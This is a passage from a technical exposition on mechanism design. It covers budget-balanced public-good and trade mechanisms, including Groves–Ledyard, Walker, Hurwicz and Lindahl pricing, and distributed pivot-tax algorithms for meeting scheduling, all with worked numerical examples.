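When the buyer's and seller's values are uniform between 0 and 1, the best voluntary and balanced rule makes them trade only if the buyer's value is at least 1/4 higher than the seller's. This preserves about 84 per cent of the possible gains. They can achieve it with a simple game in which both name a price and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, neither reports their value honestly. A seller with value c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12.

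Participation may not be a problem inside an organisation. Bergemann, van Ryzin and Li (2026) note in *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* that a retailer can order its own departments to take part in a joint planning system, so the system can be efficient, truthful and budget-balanced. Outside suppliers can refuse, so a system that relies on them must give up one of these three properties.

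### When information arrives over time

The expected-externality payments are calculated as if everybody reports before learning anything about the others. If the neighbours instead report aloud in turn and agent 1 reports 6, agent 2 then expects the others' favourites to average 4.5, but its charge is still based on an average of 3, so its best report is again one hour too low.

Recomputing agent 2's expected externality from agent 1's report would bring back the fault of the ring of realised taxes, because agent 1 pays half of that externality and could lower it by misreporting. If agent 1 claims 0 instead of 6, the expected externality falls by 18 on average. Agent 1 then saves 9, while the lie costs it only 6.

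Athey and Segal (2013), in *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, solved this problem for groups that make decisions over many periods while their members keep learning. Each agent receives only the change in the others' expected value caused by its new report. Before the report, that change is zero on average, whatever anyone reported earlier. Agent 1 can therefore pay half of agent 2's reward, because agent 1's reports cannot change the average size of that reward.

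The table shows the payments when the neighbours report 6, 3 and 0 in that order.

| Agent | Others' expected value before the report | After the report | Reward | Payment, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reports 6) | 11 | 10.67 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 2 (reports 3) | 20.67 | 21.33 | 0.67 | −1.5 |
| 3 (reports 0) | 19.33 | 18 | −1.33 | 1.5 |

Each agent's "others" are different people, so the figures in one row can't be reused in the next. The payments sum to zero, and honesty is best for each agent given what it has heard, as long as those who report later are honest. The method still requires the agents to share correct odds, and one agent's information must not directly affect another's. If agent 1 expects agent 3 to exaggerate, agent 1 no longer expects agent 3's reward to average zero.

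### Balance without knowing the odds

A designer may know that people's values are independent draws from the same distribution without knowing which distribution. Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, calls payments weakly robust if they make truthful reporting optimal whichever distribution it is. Dominant-strategy truthfulness is sufficient for weak robustness, but Hellwig doesn't know whether it is necessary. Hellwig proved that for a yes-or-no project and more than two people, no weakly robust rule that treats people alike is both efficient and budget-balanced.

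The proof finds one profile at which the payments must fall short. Suppose the footbridge, which costs 9, may be worth 0, 1.5 or 8.25 to each of the three residents. At the profile 8.25, 8.25 and 0, they should build.

- If high values are almost certain, a resident can be nearly sure that the other two both report 8.25. The group then builds whatever the resident says, so the payment cannot depend on its report. When all three report 8.25, each pays 3, so a resident who reports 0 alongside two high reports must also pay 3.
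- If zeros are almost certain, the important case is the one in which exactly one other resident reports 8.25. A resident who reports 0 then prevents the bridge and pays nothing. A resident who values the bridge at 1.5 and says so gets it built, and cannot be asked for more than 1.5, or it would claim 0. A resident who values it at 8.25 can make the same claim of 1.5, so it also pays at most 1.5.

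The three payments at this profile therefore total at most 3 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 6, which is less than the bridge's cost of 9. An ordinary expected-externality rule avoids this shortfall because its designer knows the probabilities and can adjust the payments to them.

The problem becomes less serious as the group grows. Hellwig shows that if the cost per person stays the same, the probability that the pivot tax collects any surplus tends to zero. An agent can be pivotal only if the group's total net value is within a fixed distance of zero, which becomes unlikely in a large group.

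### A menu of payment rules

Odahara (2026), in *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity*, balances the budget by keeping agents uncertain about which payment rule will apply. The designer publishes several balanced rules before anyone reports. After the reports, an outside event that no agent can influence selects one. The agents know which rules are possible but not how likely each one is.

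Suppose three bidders value an item at 9, 6 and 1. The second-price auction gives it to bidder 1, who pays 6, and the others pay nothing. Odahara replaces these payments with two rules.

| Bidder | Value | Second-price auction | Rule A | Rule B | Highest payment under A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 6 | 0 | 0 | |

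Whoever wins, rule A splits the auction revenue s equally between bidders 2 and 3, and rule B gives all of it to bidder 1. Under rule B, bidder 1 therefore gets its whole payment back when it wins. Both rules balance the budget for any bids.

Neither rule is truthful by itself, but honesty remains a dominant strategy if each bidder judges a report by the worst payment it could lead to. The worst case is always rule A for bidder 1 and rule B for the others, where each bidder pays exactly what it would pay in the ordinary auction, and the group keeps all the money.

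The method fails if the agents know the odds. Any average of balanced rules is also balanced, so the expected payments sum to zero rather than to the auction's total of 6. With a fair coin, the expected payments are 3, −1.5 and −1.5, and bidder 2 can gain by exaggerating. If it bids 8.90 instead of 6, it still loses the auction but receives 4.45 instead of 3 under rule A, an average gain of about 0.73.

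Even without knowing the odds, bidder 2 has little reason to bid honestly. Rule B leaves it with zero whether it bids 6 or 8.90, so it is indifferent if it considers only the worst case. If it gives rule A any weight, it prefers to exaggerate.

The more the bidders know about the odds of each rule, the larger the payments have to be. Suppose there are three rules, and the bidders know that each will be selected with a probability of at least 26.7 per cent. Odahara's payments are then (14, −7, −7), (−1, 8, −7) or (−1, −7, 8). In the worst case bidder 1 pays 14 with a probability of 46.7 per cent, so the expected payment is again 6. But if the first rule is selected, bidder 1 pays 14 for an item worth 9.

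Odahara recommends the menu for single or irregular settlements, because people who used it repeatedly would learn the odds. Cavallo's rebates return only 2.67 of the 6 in this auction, but they don't depend on how the bidders think about uncertainty. Odahara considers them the more robust choice if the organiser may keep some money. The menu in this form also works only if the original payments never run a deficit, so it cannot supply the subsidy that the buyer and the seller need.

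## Taxes that balance in Nash equilibrium

Expected-externality payments balance the budget, but they require everyone to know the odds of each valuation. A group without this knowledge can still balance its budget exactly if the efficient decision only has to be a Nash equilibrium outcome. *Efficient Provision of Public Goods* argues that a designer must rely on Nash equilibrium to get both efficiency and a balanced budget, in and out of equilibrium, without restricting preferences to a narrow class. In the best-known schemes of this kind, agents send one or two numbers instead of a valuation.

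### Sending a number

Suppose a public good costs c per unit. Each agent sends a number m_i, which may be negative, and the group provides the level y = Σ_i m_i. Whatever the others send, an agent can add to or subtract from their total to reach any level it likes, so the messages can be a Nash equilibrium only if all the agents want the same level.

Without taxes, the courtyard has no equilibrium, because agent 1 would always raise the total to six hours and agent 3 would always lower it to zero. Fixed cost shares don't solve this problem. Groves and Ledyard noted that equilibria with fixed shares are efficient but rarely exist, because the shares would have to happen to match the agents' tastes.

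The tax must lead the agents to want the same level of the good, and that level must be efficient. At an equilibrium, agent i's marginal value for the good equals its marginal tax, which is the extra tax it would pay for raising the level by changing its message. If the marginal taxes add up to c, so do the marginal values, and the level is efficient when valuations are concave. The designer therefore looks for taxes that add up to cy at every message profile, with marginal taxes that add up to c.

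### The Groves–Ledyard tax

Groves and Ledyard found such a tax in 1977. With equal cost shares, agent i pays

t_i = cy/n + (γ/2) · [ ((n − 1)/n)(m_i − μ_i)² − σ_i² ].

Here μ_i is the mean of the other agents' messages, σ_i² is their sample variance, and γ is a positive number the designer chooses. An agent pays more the further its request is from the others' average, and it receives a refund that grows with the variance of the others' requests, which it can't influence.

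The refunds balance the budget exactly. Let M be the mean of all n messages. Agent i's distance from the others' mean is n/(n − 1) times its distance from M, so the squared terms add up to

(n/(n − 1)) · Σ_i (m_i − M)²,

which is n times the sample variance of all the messages. The σ_i² add up to the same amount, by the property of variances that balances the equal split in the courtyard. The two sums cancel whatever the agents send, and only the cost cy remains. The proof needs at least three agents, since a single message has no sample variance.

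Putting the terms together gives a simpler form of the tax:

t_i = cy/n + (γn/(2(n − 2))) · [ (m_i − M)² − average squared distance from M ].

Agents whose requests are unusually far from the mean pay those whose requests are close to it.

The equilibrium level y is also efficient. Raising m_i slightly increases agent i's tax by c/n + γ(m_i − y/n) per unit. Since the messages add up to y, the γ terms sum to zero across agents, and the marginal taxes add up to c.

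In the courtyard, where the lights cost nothing, each agent's equilibrium message solves θ_i − y = γ(m_i − y/3). When y = 3, m_i = 1 + (θ_i − 3)/γ.

| Agent | Value at y = 3 | Message, γ = 1 | Tax, γ = 1 | Utility, γ = 1 | Message, γ = 3 | Tax, γ = 3 | Utility, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (θ = 6) | 13.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 9 | 2 | 1.5 | 12 |
| 2 (θ = 3) | 4.5 | 1 | −9 | 13.5 | 1 | −3 | 7.5 |
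| 3 (θ = 0) | −4.5 | −2 | 4.5 | −9 | 0 | 1.5 | −6 |
| Sum | 13.5 | 3 | 0 | 13.5 | 3 | 0 | 13.5 |

The taxes balance even out of equilibrium. If γ = 1 and agent 3 mistakenly sends 4 instead of −2, the lights stay on for nine hours, and the taxes are −1.5, 3 and −1.5, which sum to zero.

### Why γ = 3 is special

Groves and Ledyard's tax is a Groves payment in disguise. The number m_i stands for a complete stated valuation, which in the courtyard is

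γm_i y − (γ/6)y².

The level y = Σm_i maximises the sum of these stated valuations, and the tax is a Groves payment based on them. The agents can choose only from this family of curves, which depends on γ. An agent whose true valuation is not in the family does best by choosing the curve with the same slope as its true valuation at the level the group will provide.

With γ = 1, agent 1 states the valuation 4y − y²/6, while its true valuation is 6y − y²/2. Both have a slope of 3 at three hours. At a different number of hours, agent 1 would have to state a different valuation to match its true slope, so its best message depends on the other two messages. That best message is (3θ_1 − 2s)/5, where s is the sum of the other two.

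With γ = 3, the stated valuation is 3m_i y − y²/2, and the message θ_i/3 makes it equal the true valuation at every level of y. Reporting the true valuation in this way is a dominant strategy. The taxes are 1.5, −3 and 1.5, the same as under the equal split. To choose γ this way, the designer must know the curvature of the valuations in advance.

For other values of γ, an agent's best message depends on the others' messages even without income effects, so the impossibility theorems for dominant strategies don't apply.

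The scheme doesn't need quasi-linear utility. Groves and Ledyard proved that its equilibria are Pareto-optimal in general economies with many goods, where people's demand for the public good may depend on their wealth. They also proved that, under standard conditions, a group can reach any Pareto-optimal allocation as an equilibrium after a suitable redistribution of wealth.

### Lindahl prices

Agent 3 pays 4.5 under the Groves–Ledyard tax with γ = 1, and also gets lights it doesn't want. Another way to bring about agreement is to charge each agent its own price per unit. Lindahl prices, named after the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl, are personal prices that add up to the cost of a unit and at which every agent would choose the same level. In an ordinary market, by contrast, people face the same price and buy different amounts.

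Agent i's Lindahl price equals its marginal value at the efficient level. In the courtyard, the prices are 3, 0 and −3 per hour. Agent 1 pays 9 for three hours, agent 2 pays nothing and agent 3 receives 9. Each would choose three hours at its own price, and each ends with a utility of 4.5.

The group can't find these prices just by asking. Suppose each neighbour reports a favourite level, the group chooses the average, and each neighbour pays its reported marginal value for every hour. If the others are honest, agent 1 does best by reporting 2.4 instead of 6. The lights then stay on for 1.8 hours, and its utility rises from 4.5 to 8.1. In the Nash equilibrium, the neighbours report 4, 1 and −2, the lights stay on for one hour, and total utility is 7.5, compared with 13.5 with honest reports. Groves and Ledyard used this scheme to show that rules designed to produce Lindahl prices can give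 people a reason to misstate their preferences.

### Walker's ring

Walker (1981), in *A Simple Incentive Compatible Scheme for Attaining Lindahl Allocations*, solved this problem by letting each agent's neighbours set its price. The level is again the sum of the messages. The agents stand in a circle, and agent i pays

t_i = (c/n + m_{i+1} − m_{i+2}) · y.

Each message appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign among the prices, so the prices always add up to c and the taxes to cy. With at least three agents, m_{i+1} and m_{i+2} come from two different agents other than i, so no agent affects its own price. Each agent therefore chooses only the level it wants at the price the others set. When all agents want the same level, their prices are Lindahl prices.

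An equilibrium exists because the prices depend only on the differences between neighbours' messages. The required prices fix these differences, and the required level then fixes the messages themselves. In the courtyard, the three prices require

m_2 − m_3 = 3, m_3 − m_1 = 0 and m_1 − m_2 = −3.

Agents 1 and 3 must therefore send the same number, and agent 2 must send a number 3 higher. Since the messages must add up to 3, they are 0, 3 and 0.

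| Agent | Message | Price per hour | Tax | Value at y = 3 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | −9 | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| Sum | 3 | 0 | 0 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

The utilities are equal because the three valuations have the same curvature, which may not be true in other groups. Swapping the two neighbours in the formula changes the messages but not the outcome. *The Walker-Groves-Ledyard Mechanism*, a paper on combining the two schemes, uses the price m_{i+2} − m_{i+1}. The equilibrium messages are then 2, −1 and 2, while the prices and taxes stay the same.

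In Walker's ring, an agent's message changes its neighbours' taxes, and the price formula makes these changes cancel. The ring of pivot taxes instead passes each agent's tax to the next agent.

### Hurwicz's two-number scheme

Leonid Hurwicz had found a balanced scheme for Lindahl prices two years before Walker, in *Outcome Functions Yielding Walrasian and Lindahl Allocations at Nash Equilibrium Points* (1979). In its usual form, each agent sends a proposed level x_i and a non-negative number a_i that helps to set other people's prices. The group provides the average of the proposed levels. Agent i's price is

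R_i = c/n + a_{i+1} − a_{i+2},

and its tax is

t_i = R_i y + a_i(x_i − x_{i+1})² − a_{i+1}(x_{i+1} − x_{i+2})².

The squared terms are fines for proposing a different level from the next agent's. Each agent's fine goes to the agent before it in the circle, so the fines cancel and the budget balances at every message profile.

In agent i's own tax, a_i affects only the fine. If agent i disagrees with the next agent about the level, it can avoid the fine by setting a_i to zero. So in equilibrium nobody pays a fine, and each agent faces only its price R_i. In one equilibrium of the courtyard example, all three neighbours propose three hours and send 1, 4 and 1 as their price numbers. The prices are then 3, 0 and −3, as under Walker's scheme.

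The longer message is easier to interpret because it separates the level from the prices. In this equilibrium, everyone proposes three hours, which is what the group provides. Walker's messages have no such meaning, since agent 1, who wants six hours, and agent 3, who wants none, both send 0.

A drawback of this separation is that when the proposed levels agree, an agent is indifferent between all values of a_i, so it has no reason of its own to send the number that gives the others the right prices. Adding the same amount to all three price numbers also leaves every tax unchanged, so there are infinitely many equilibria with the same outcome. Walker showed that one number per agent is enough, and Sato showed in 1981 that no scheme for Lindahl allocations can use fewer if it relies only on what each agent knows about itself. But according to Healy and Mathevet, in *Designing Stable Mechanisms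 for Economic Environments*, two numbers per agent can combine Lindahl prices with reliable adjustment towards equilibrium, which one number can't.

### Who gains by taking part

Under Walker's scheme, an agent can always cancel the others' requests by sending the negative of their sum. The level is then zero and the agent pays nothing. Since every agent has this option, no agent is worse off at an equilibrium than with no lights and no payments.

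No balanced Groves payments can do this in the courtyard example. Walker's scheme can because each agent's message only has to be best against the messages the others send in equilibrium.

The Groves–Ledyard tax gives no such guarantee. Agent 3's equilibrium utility is −4.5 − 4.5/γ, which is negative for every γ. A larger γ brings the equilibrium messages closer together and so shrinks the taxes, but agent 3 never receives compensation for the unwanted light.

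The comparison changes if the other two neighbours would run the lights without the absent agent. Agent 1 would then get 1.5 hours of light without paying, which is worth 7.875 to it, so it would rather stay out than get 4.5 under Walker's scheme. With the Groves–Ledyard tax and γ = 1, everyone is better off taking part, because agent 1 gets 9 and agent 3 gets −9 instead of the −10.125 it would get by staying out. Taking part remains better for everyone at any γ of at least 0.8.

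In another 1979 paper, Hurwicz proved that, under some continuity conditions, a scheme must use Lindahl prices if it is to be efficient and leave nobody worse off than with no public good. The reason is easiest to see when each agent's tax is a convex function of the level of the public good that the agent brings about, as it is under both schemes.

Let y be the level in an equilibrium, and let p_i be agent i's marginal value there. Suppose someone who values every unit at exactly p_i takes agent i's place. The same messages are still an equilibrium, because this person's marginal value equals the marginal tax at y, and the tax is convex. The person's utility is p_i y − t_i, so participation requires t_i to be at most p_i y. The p_i add up to c by efficiency, so these limits add up to cy. The taxes also add up to cy by balance, so each agent pays exactly p_i y, its Lindahl price times the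 level.

### When the tax exceeds an agent's wealth

When consumers have limited wealth, a Groves–Ledyard equilibrium may not exist. In *The Existence of Efficient and Incentive Compatible Equilibria with Public Goods*, Groves and Ledyard (1980) describe a group in which all but one consumer would spend everything they have on the public good, while the remaining one doesn't care about it.

Suppose there are three consumers with 10 each, the good costs 1 per unit and γ = 1. The indifferent consumer wants only to keep its tax low, so it sends a message 0.5 below those of the other two, which gives each of them a small refund. If those two spend everything they have, the level of the good is 30.125, although the group has only 30. The indifferent consumer would owe 10.125.

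Groves and Ledyard proved that an equilibrium exists under standard conditions if every efficient allocation also leaves some minimum amount of other goods for private consumption. The minimum can be smaller when γ is larger. Hurwicz's and Walker's schemes don't need this extra condition, because they have an equilibrium whenever Lindahl prices exist.

### Combining the two taxes

In experiments, play settles down more easily under the Groves–Ledyard tax than under Walker's. *The Walker-Groves-Ledyard Mechanism* therefore adds a small amount of Walker's pricing to the Groves–Ledyard tax. Both taxes balance the budget and have an efficient equilibrium, so the combination does too.

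Whether this helps the worst-off agent depends on the order of the neighbours. In the courtyard example with γ = 3, adding the price m_{i+2} − m_{i+1} gives equilibrium messages of 2, 0.5 and 0.5 and taxes of 2.25, 3.375 and −5.625. The utilities are 11.25, 1.125 and 1.125, so no agent ends below zero. If the price is m_{i+1} − m_{i+2} instead, agent 3's utility is −6.75, worse than the −6 it gets from the Groves–Ledyard tax alone.

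Averaged over the two orders, agent 3's utility is about −2.8. The paper proves a more general version for any group of three or more agents. The agent with the lowest marginal value does better on average over all seatings of the others if γ is large, the added weight is small, and each agent's price depends on its two neighbours. It may still do worse in a particular group.

### What agents need to know

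A Nash equilibrium is hard to reach when people don't know each other's values. Under Walker's scheme, agent 3's equilibrium message is 0 when agent 2's favourite level is three hours, but −1.33 when agent 2's favourite is zero, even though agent 3's own tastes are the same in both cases. Agent 3 therefore can't calculate its equilibrium message from its own valuation alone.

If agent 3 guesses wrongly and sends −1.33 while the others send 0 and 3, the lights stay on for 1.67 hours. The budget still balances, but total utility falls from 13.5 to 10.83. Other mistakes change only the taxes. If each neighbour naively requests a third of its favourite level, the messages are 2, 1 and 0, and the lights stay on for the right three hours. The taxes are then 3, −6 and 3, which leaves agent 3 with a utility of −7.5, because Walker's guarantee that nobody loses holds only in equilibrium.

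Van Essen and Walker (2015), in *A Simple Market-Like Allocation Mechanism for Public Goods*, consider this a serious weakness of the whole approach. They argue that even a scheme with good stability properties will seldom be exactly in equilibrium, and that its outcomes out of equilibrium can leave some or all participants far worse off than if nobody had intervened.

### Two defences of Nash equilibrium

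Groves and Ledyard assumed that each agent takes the others' messages as given and chooses its own best message. They defended this assumption by comparing it with a competitive market, where shoppers take prices as given and don't consider how their own purchases affect those prices.

They conceded that a sophisticated agent could gain by looking further ahead. Under Walker's scheme, suppose agent 1 always behaves as if its favourite were 2.4 hours, and the others adjust until their messages are best replies. The outcome has the Lindahl prices for favourites of 2.4, 3 and 0. Agent 1 gets a utility of 8.1 instead of 4.5, the same as if it had lied in the scheme that asks for marginal values. Walker's ring therefore removes the incentive to misstate preferences only for agents who don't expect the others to react.

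The other defence treats a Nash equilibrium as the end point of repeated adjustment, which doesn't require agents to know each other's valuations. Each agent sees the current messages and changes its own to suit itself, until nobody wants to change. Van Essen (2009), in *A Simple Supermodular Mechanism that Implements Lindahl Allocations*, notes that this interpretation fits most public-goods experiments, in which participants know only their own payoffs.

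Agents need little information to adjust their messages. An agent can calculate its Groves–Ledyard tax from the mean and variance of the others' messages, and its Walker tax from the others' total and its own price. Exact balance at every message profile also becomes more valuable, because the group makes real payments while it is still adjusting. If a scheme balanced only in equilibrium, somebody would have to cover the deficits or dispose of the surpluses that arose before then. The defence still depends on whether the messages converge, which varies between schemes.

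### More than one equilibrium

If a scheme has several equilibria, agents may aim for different ones. In the courtyard example, the Groves–Ledyard tax has only one equilibrium, since adding up the three agents' conditions gives y = 3, which then determines each agent's message. Page and Tassier proved in 2010 that the tax has only one equilibrium whenever utility is quasi-linear.

With income effects, there may be many equilibria. *Counting Groves-Ledyard equilibria via degree theory* (Bergstrom, Simon and Titus, 1983) investigates this problem. Under Groves and Ledyard's conditions, all the equilibria are Pareto-optimal, so they differ in how they distribute the gains among the agents. Healy and Mathevet point out that the undesirable equilibria are unstable and disappear when γ is large enough.

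A very large γ creates a different problem, because the tax then penalises any departure from the average so heavily that almost any consensus is nearly an equilibrium. Suppose γ = 100 and all three neighbours send 2, which keeps the lights on for six hours. Agent 3 loses 18 from the unwanted light, but its best reply is to lower its message by only about 0.09, which raises its utility by 0.27. With γ = 3, its best reply would be to lower its message by 2, which would raise its utility by 6. So raising γ reduces agent 3's equilibrium tax but also weakens its incentive to move away from a bad consensus.

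### Why two agents are too few

Walker's ring does not work with two agents. Each agent's price may depend only on the other's message, and the two prices must always add up to c. If agent 1's price changed with agent 2's message, agent 2's price would have to change too, but agent 2 may not affect its own price. Both prices must therefore be constant, and the agents will want the same level of the public good only by coincidence.

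No other smooth tax based on single-number messages solves the problem. Suppose only agents 1 and 2 live around the courtyard, the level is m_1 + m_2, and agent 1 pays agent 2 t(m_1, m_2). In equilibrium, agent 1's marginal value equals the slope of t in m_1, and agent 2's equals minus the slope of t in m_2. The marginal values sum to zero at the efficient level, so the two slopes must be equal. Since different tastes lead to different equilibrium messages, this must hold throughout the range of possible messages. So t depends only on m_1 + m_2, which is the level.

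Such a payment can't work for all preferences. With favourites of 6 and 3 hours, the efficient level is 4.5 hours, and the payment must rise by 1.5 per extra hour at that level. With favourites of 5 and 4 hours, the efficient level is still 4.5 hours, but the payment must rise by only 0.5 per extra hour.

With two agents, taxes can balance in Nash equilibrium if the agents send longer messages. In Van Essen's scheme, each person submits a request and a forecast of the level that will be provided, which is the average of the requests. Each person's price depends on the others' requests and the next person's forecast. Both people pay fines if either forecast is wrong.

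In Van Essen's example, a unit costs 4 and the two people's marginal values are 6 − y and 8 − y, where y is the number of units. The efficient level is 5, with Lindahl prices of 1 and 3. In equilibrium, they request 4 and 6, and both forecast 5. But the budget balances only if the forecasts are right. If the person who requests 6 forecasts 6 instead of 5, they pay a total of 26 for five units that cost 20.

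Exact balance is possible for two people. *Balanced outcome functions yielding Walrasian and Lindahl allocations at Nash equilibrium points* (Hurwicz, 1979) covers groups of two or more. Van Essen and Walker have a scheme for two people that balances at every message profile. They start from trade because dividing the cost of a public good between two people is essentially the same problem as agreeing on a sale. A buyer and a seller each name a price and a maximum quantity. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade the smaller of the two quantities at the average price. Otherwise they don't trade. People who propose only trades they would be happy to see carried out never end up worse off than without the trade, whether or not the proposals are an equilibrium.

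This safety comes with many equilibria. Suppose q units are worth 6q − q²/2 to the buyer and cost the seller q²/2. The efficient trade is three units at a price of 3, which gives a total gain of 9. But if both propose a price of 2 and a quantity of one unit, neither can gain by changing its proposal alone, and the total gain is 5. Not trading at all is also an equilibrium. The efficient trade is the only equilibrium outcome that the buyer and the seller can't improve on by changing their proposals together.

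## Taxes that use only the reports of network neighbours

Walker's ring gives each agent neighbours by numbering the group. In this section, neighbours are agents who already have a direct link, for example because they share meetings, have windows lit by the same lamp, or know each other. These links can help to balance the budget, because an agent in one part of a network often has no influence on what happens in another. They can also make balance harder if agents see only their neighbours' messages.

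### Computing pivot taxes along a chain

Suppose three meetings, A, B and C, must each take place in the morning or the afternoon. Four people attend them, and each shares meetings only with the people next to them in a chain.

- Agent 1 attends A and values a morning slot at 5.
- Agent 2 attends A and B, and values an afternoon slot at 3 for A and 2 for B.
- Agent 3 attends B and C, and values a morning slot for B at 6 and an afternoon slot for C at 1.
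- Agent 4 attends C and values a morning slot at 5.

Agents 2 and 3 also each gain 1 if their two meetings are not both in the morning.

Petcu, Faltings and Parkes (2008), in *M-DPOP*, showed how agents can find the efficient decision and the pivot taxes by sending messages to each other. In the chain, agents 1 and 2 work out the highest total value they can get for each time of meeting B, which is 5 for the morning and 8 for the afternoon. Agents 3 and 4 do the same and get 11 and 6. The totals are 16 and 14, so B takes place in the morning. Each pair then picks the best time for its other meeting, which is also the morning. In larger networks, the agents arrange the decisions in a tree and pass tables of these values up it. The number of messages grows only in proportion to the size of the network, but the tables become very large if the network is densely connected.

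To find the taxes, the agents repeat the calculation with each agent left out in turn. Without agent 4, meeting C would move to the afternoon and agent 3 would get 8 instead of 6, so agent 3 reports a loss of 2 to a bank, which charges agent 4 that amount. The taxes for agents 1 to 4 are 4, 0, 3 and 2.

The other agents calculate each agent's tax, so an agent cannot tamper with its own. Petcu and colleagues proved that following the algorithm honestly is an ex post Nash equilibrium, meaning that it is best for each agent if the others do too, whatever their valuations are. This is weaker than dominant-strategy truthfulness because each agent relies on the others to compute and pass on messages correctly.

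The bank is the only central authority, and it keeps the taxes. In some test problems, the taxes took up to 35 per cent of the total value.

### Returning a tax to someone who cannot affect it

*A Class of Algorithms for Distributed Constraint Optimization* (Petcu, 2007) extends the algorithm to return some of this money. Under the own-report rule, an agent can safely receive any tax that its own report could not have changed.

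Agent 4's tax of 2 can go to agent 1, because agent 1 cannot influence meeting C. Even if agent 1 could force meeting A into either slot, meeting B would stay in the morning. With A in the morning, the other three agents get 11 if B is in the morning and 9 if it is in the afternoon. With A in the afternoon, they get 15 and 12 respectively. B also stays in the morning when agent 4 is left out. Petcu's algorithm makes this check by passing along the network a list of the options that a candidate could force, until only one option remains.

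Agent 2 cannot receive agent 4's tax because agent 2's report can change that tax. If agent 2 claimed a very high value for an afternoon slot, it could move B, and agent 4's tax would fall to 1. By similar reasoning, agent 1's tax of 4 can go to agent 4 but not to agent 3.

Nobody can receive all of agent 3's tax. Agent 1 could lower it by moving A to the afternoon. Agent 4 could raise it by claiming to care less about meeting C, because agent 3 would then win that decision too and pay for it.

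| Agent | Value | Pivot tax | Refund | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Sum | 16 | 9 | 6 | 13 |

These refunds depend on the algorithm picking the right recipients. It has to choose the recipient of each tax without looking at the reports, so it draws one at random from the agents who share no meeting with the taxpayer. For agent 4's tax, the draw is equally likely to pick agent 1, who receives the tax, or agent 2, in which case the tax is not returned. On average, the draw returns 3 of the 9. Petcu allows only one draw for each tax, because rival candidates would otherwise gain by making each other look influential.

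Splitting each tax among several recipients can return more of the money. Faltings had pointed out that a pivot tax is a sum of separate losses, and the payment for each loss can go to a different recipient. Agent 3's tax of 3 is entirely agent 2's loss on meetings A and B, which agent 4 cannot affect. If agent 4 receives this tax as well, the whole 9 returns to the group.

Petcu did not adopt this refinement because some parts of an agent's tax can be negative. If two agents with similar wishes can win a decision only together, each benefits from the other's presence, so part of each agent's tax is a payment to that agent. If the bank returns the positive parts and covers the negative ones, it can run a deficit.

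### Cutting off an agent's influence

Petcu's second extension, BB-M-DPOP, guarantees exact budget balance. It follows Faltings's suggestion of leaving out different agents in different parts of a problem, so it ignores an agent's reports only where they could affect the tax that agent will receive.

Suppose agent 3 values a morning slot for B at 3.5 instead of 6. The efficient plan now puts B in the afternoon, for a total of 14. This choice depends on agent 1, because agent 2 wants a free morning slot more when A is also in the morning. To let agent 1 receive agent 4's tax, the group first chooses the times of B and C ignoring agent 1, then chooses the time of A with agent 1's report included. This puts all three meetings in the morning, for a total of 13.5, which is 0.5 less than under the efficient plan. Agent 4 now pays agent 1 a tax of 2, whatever agent 1 reports. Under the efficient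 plan, agent 4's tax would have been 1.5, and all of it would have been wasted.

Agent 2 can gain by misreporting in this example, although Petcu writes that no agent can do so under this algorithm. Agent 2 values an afternoon slot for B at 3, since A will be in the morning. The group counts only 2, because it assumes that A will be in the afternoon when it chooses the time of B. If agent 2 claims that an afternoon slot for B is worth 3 in any case, the group moves B to the afternoon. Agent 2 then gains 3 and pays only the 2.5 that agent 3 loses. Faltings argued that the other agents still face an ordinary pivot tax, in a problem with an extra term added at the point of the cut. That term can depend on their own reports, as it does for agent 2, so truthful reporting is sure to be optimal only for agents whose valuations do not span the cut.

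### The meeting-scheduling experiments

Petcu tested both extensions on simulated organisations with 5 to 50 agents. About 70 per cent of the meetings were within a department, and the rest were between a department and the one above or below it. Each agent attended one to five meetings and valued each possible time at a random amount between 0 and 10.

| Rule | Agents' total utility, share of the maximum |
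|---|---|
| Pivot tax, money wasted | 71% |
| Partial refunds, efficient decisions | 89% |
| BB-M-DPOP, exact balance | 97% |

Partial refunds returned a larger share of the taxes as the organisation grew, reaching nearly 70 per cent, because a larger network has more agents who are far from any given tax. *BB-M-DPOP* (2007), another report by the same group, gives a higher figure of more than 80 per cent whenever there were more than 10 agents. The difference may come from different versions of the method or different test problems. Each result in Petcu's thesis is an average over only 10 random problems, and the comparison measures waste when agents follow the algorithm, not how much they could gain by deviating.

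Partial refunds require checking each candidate's influence, which with 50 agents took about 100 times as much message traffic as M-DPOP alone. BB-M-DPOP required 36 per cent more traffic than M-DPOP. Both extensions also need a trusted party to arrange the decisions in a tree, because the shape of the tree affects who gets refunds.

### Giving people a reason to invite others

So far we have assumed that everyone affected by a decision takes part in it. Zhang, Zhao and Chen (2020), in *Redistribution Mechanism on Networks*, studied an owner who wants to give an item to whoever values it most but can contact only a few people. Others hear about the item only if those people pass on the news, and doing so invites competitors.

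Cavallo's rebates fail in this setting for two reasons. First, if only a friend of a friend wants the item, the person who introduced them has a negative pivot tax, because without that person nobody would get any value. The owner must pay this sum and may have no revenue to cover it. Second, rebates shrink as more people share them. In one example with five agents, a person who receives 3/5 when everybody invites their friends would receive 1 if two people invited nobody.

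Zhang and colleagues instead reward people for the size of the branch they bring in, where an agent's branch is the agent and everyone who can hear the news only through it. The owner finds the highest bidder and follows the chain of introductions towards that person. Each agent on the chain owes the highest value reported outside its own branch. The first one who values the item at that amount or more keeps it, and each of the others passes it on and gets its money back from the next agent. Whenever the amount owed rises, the agent at that step and the others introduced by the same person share the increase. Each one's share is

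(size of its branch / size of all these branches) × the increase if its branch were absent.

In their example, the owner knows a, b and c, whose branches have 4, 8 and 4 members, and the highest bidder is in b's branch.

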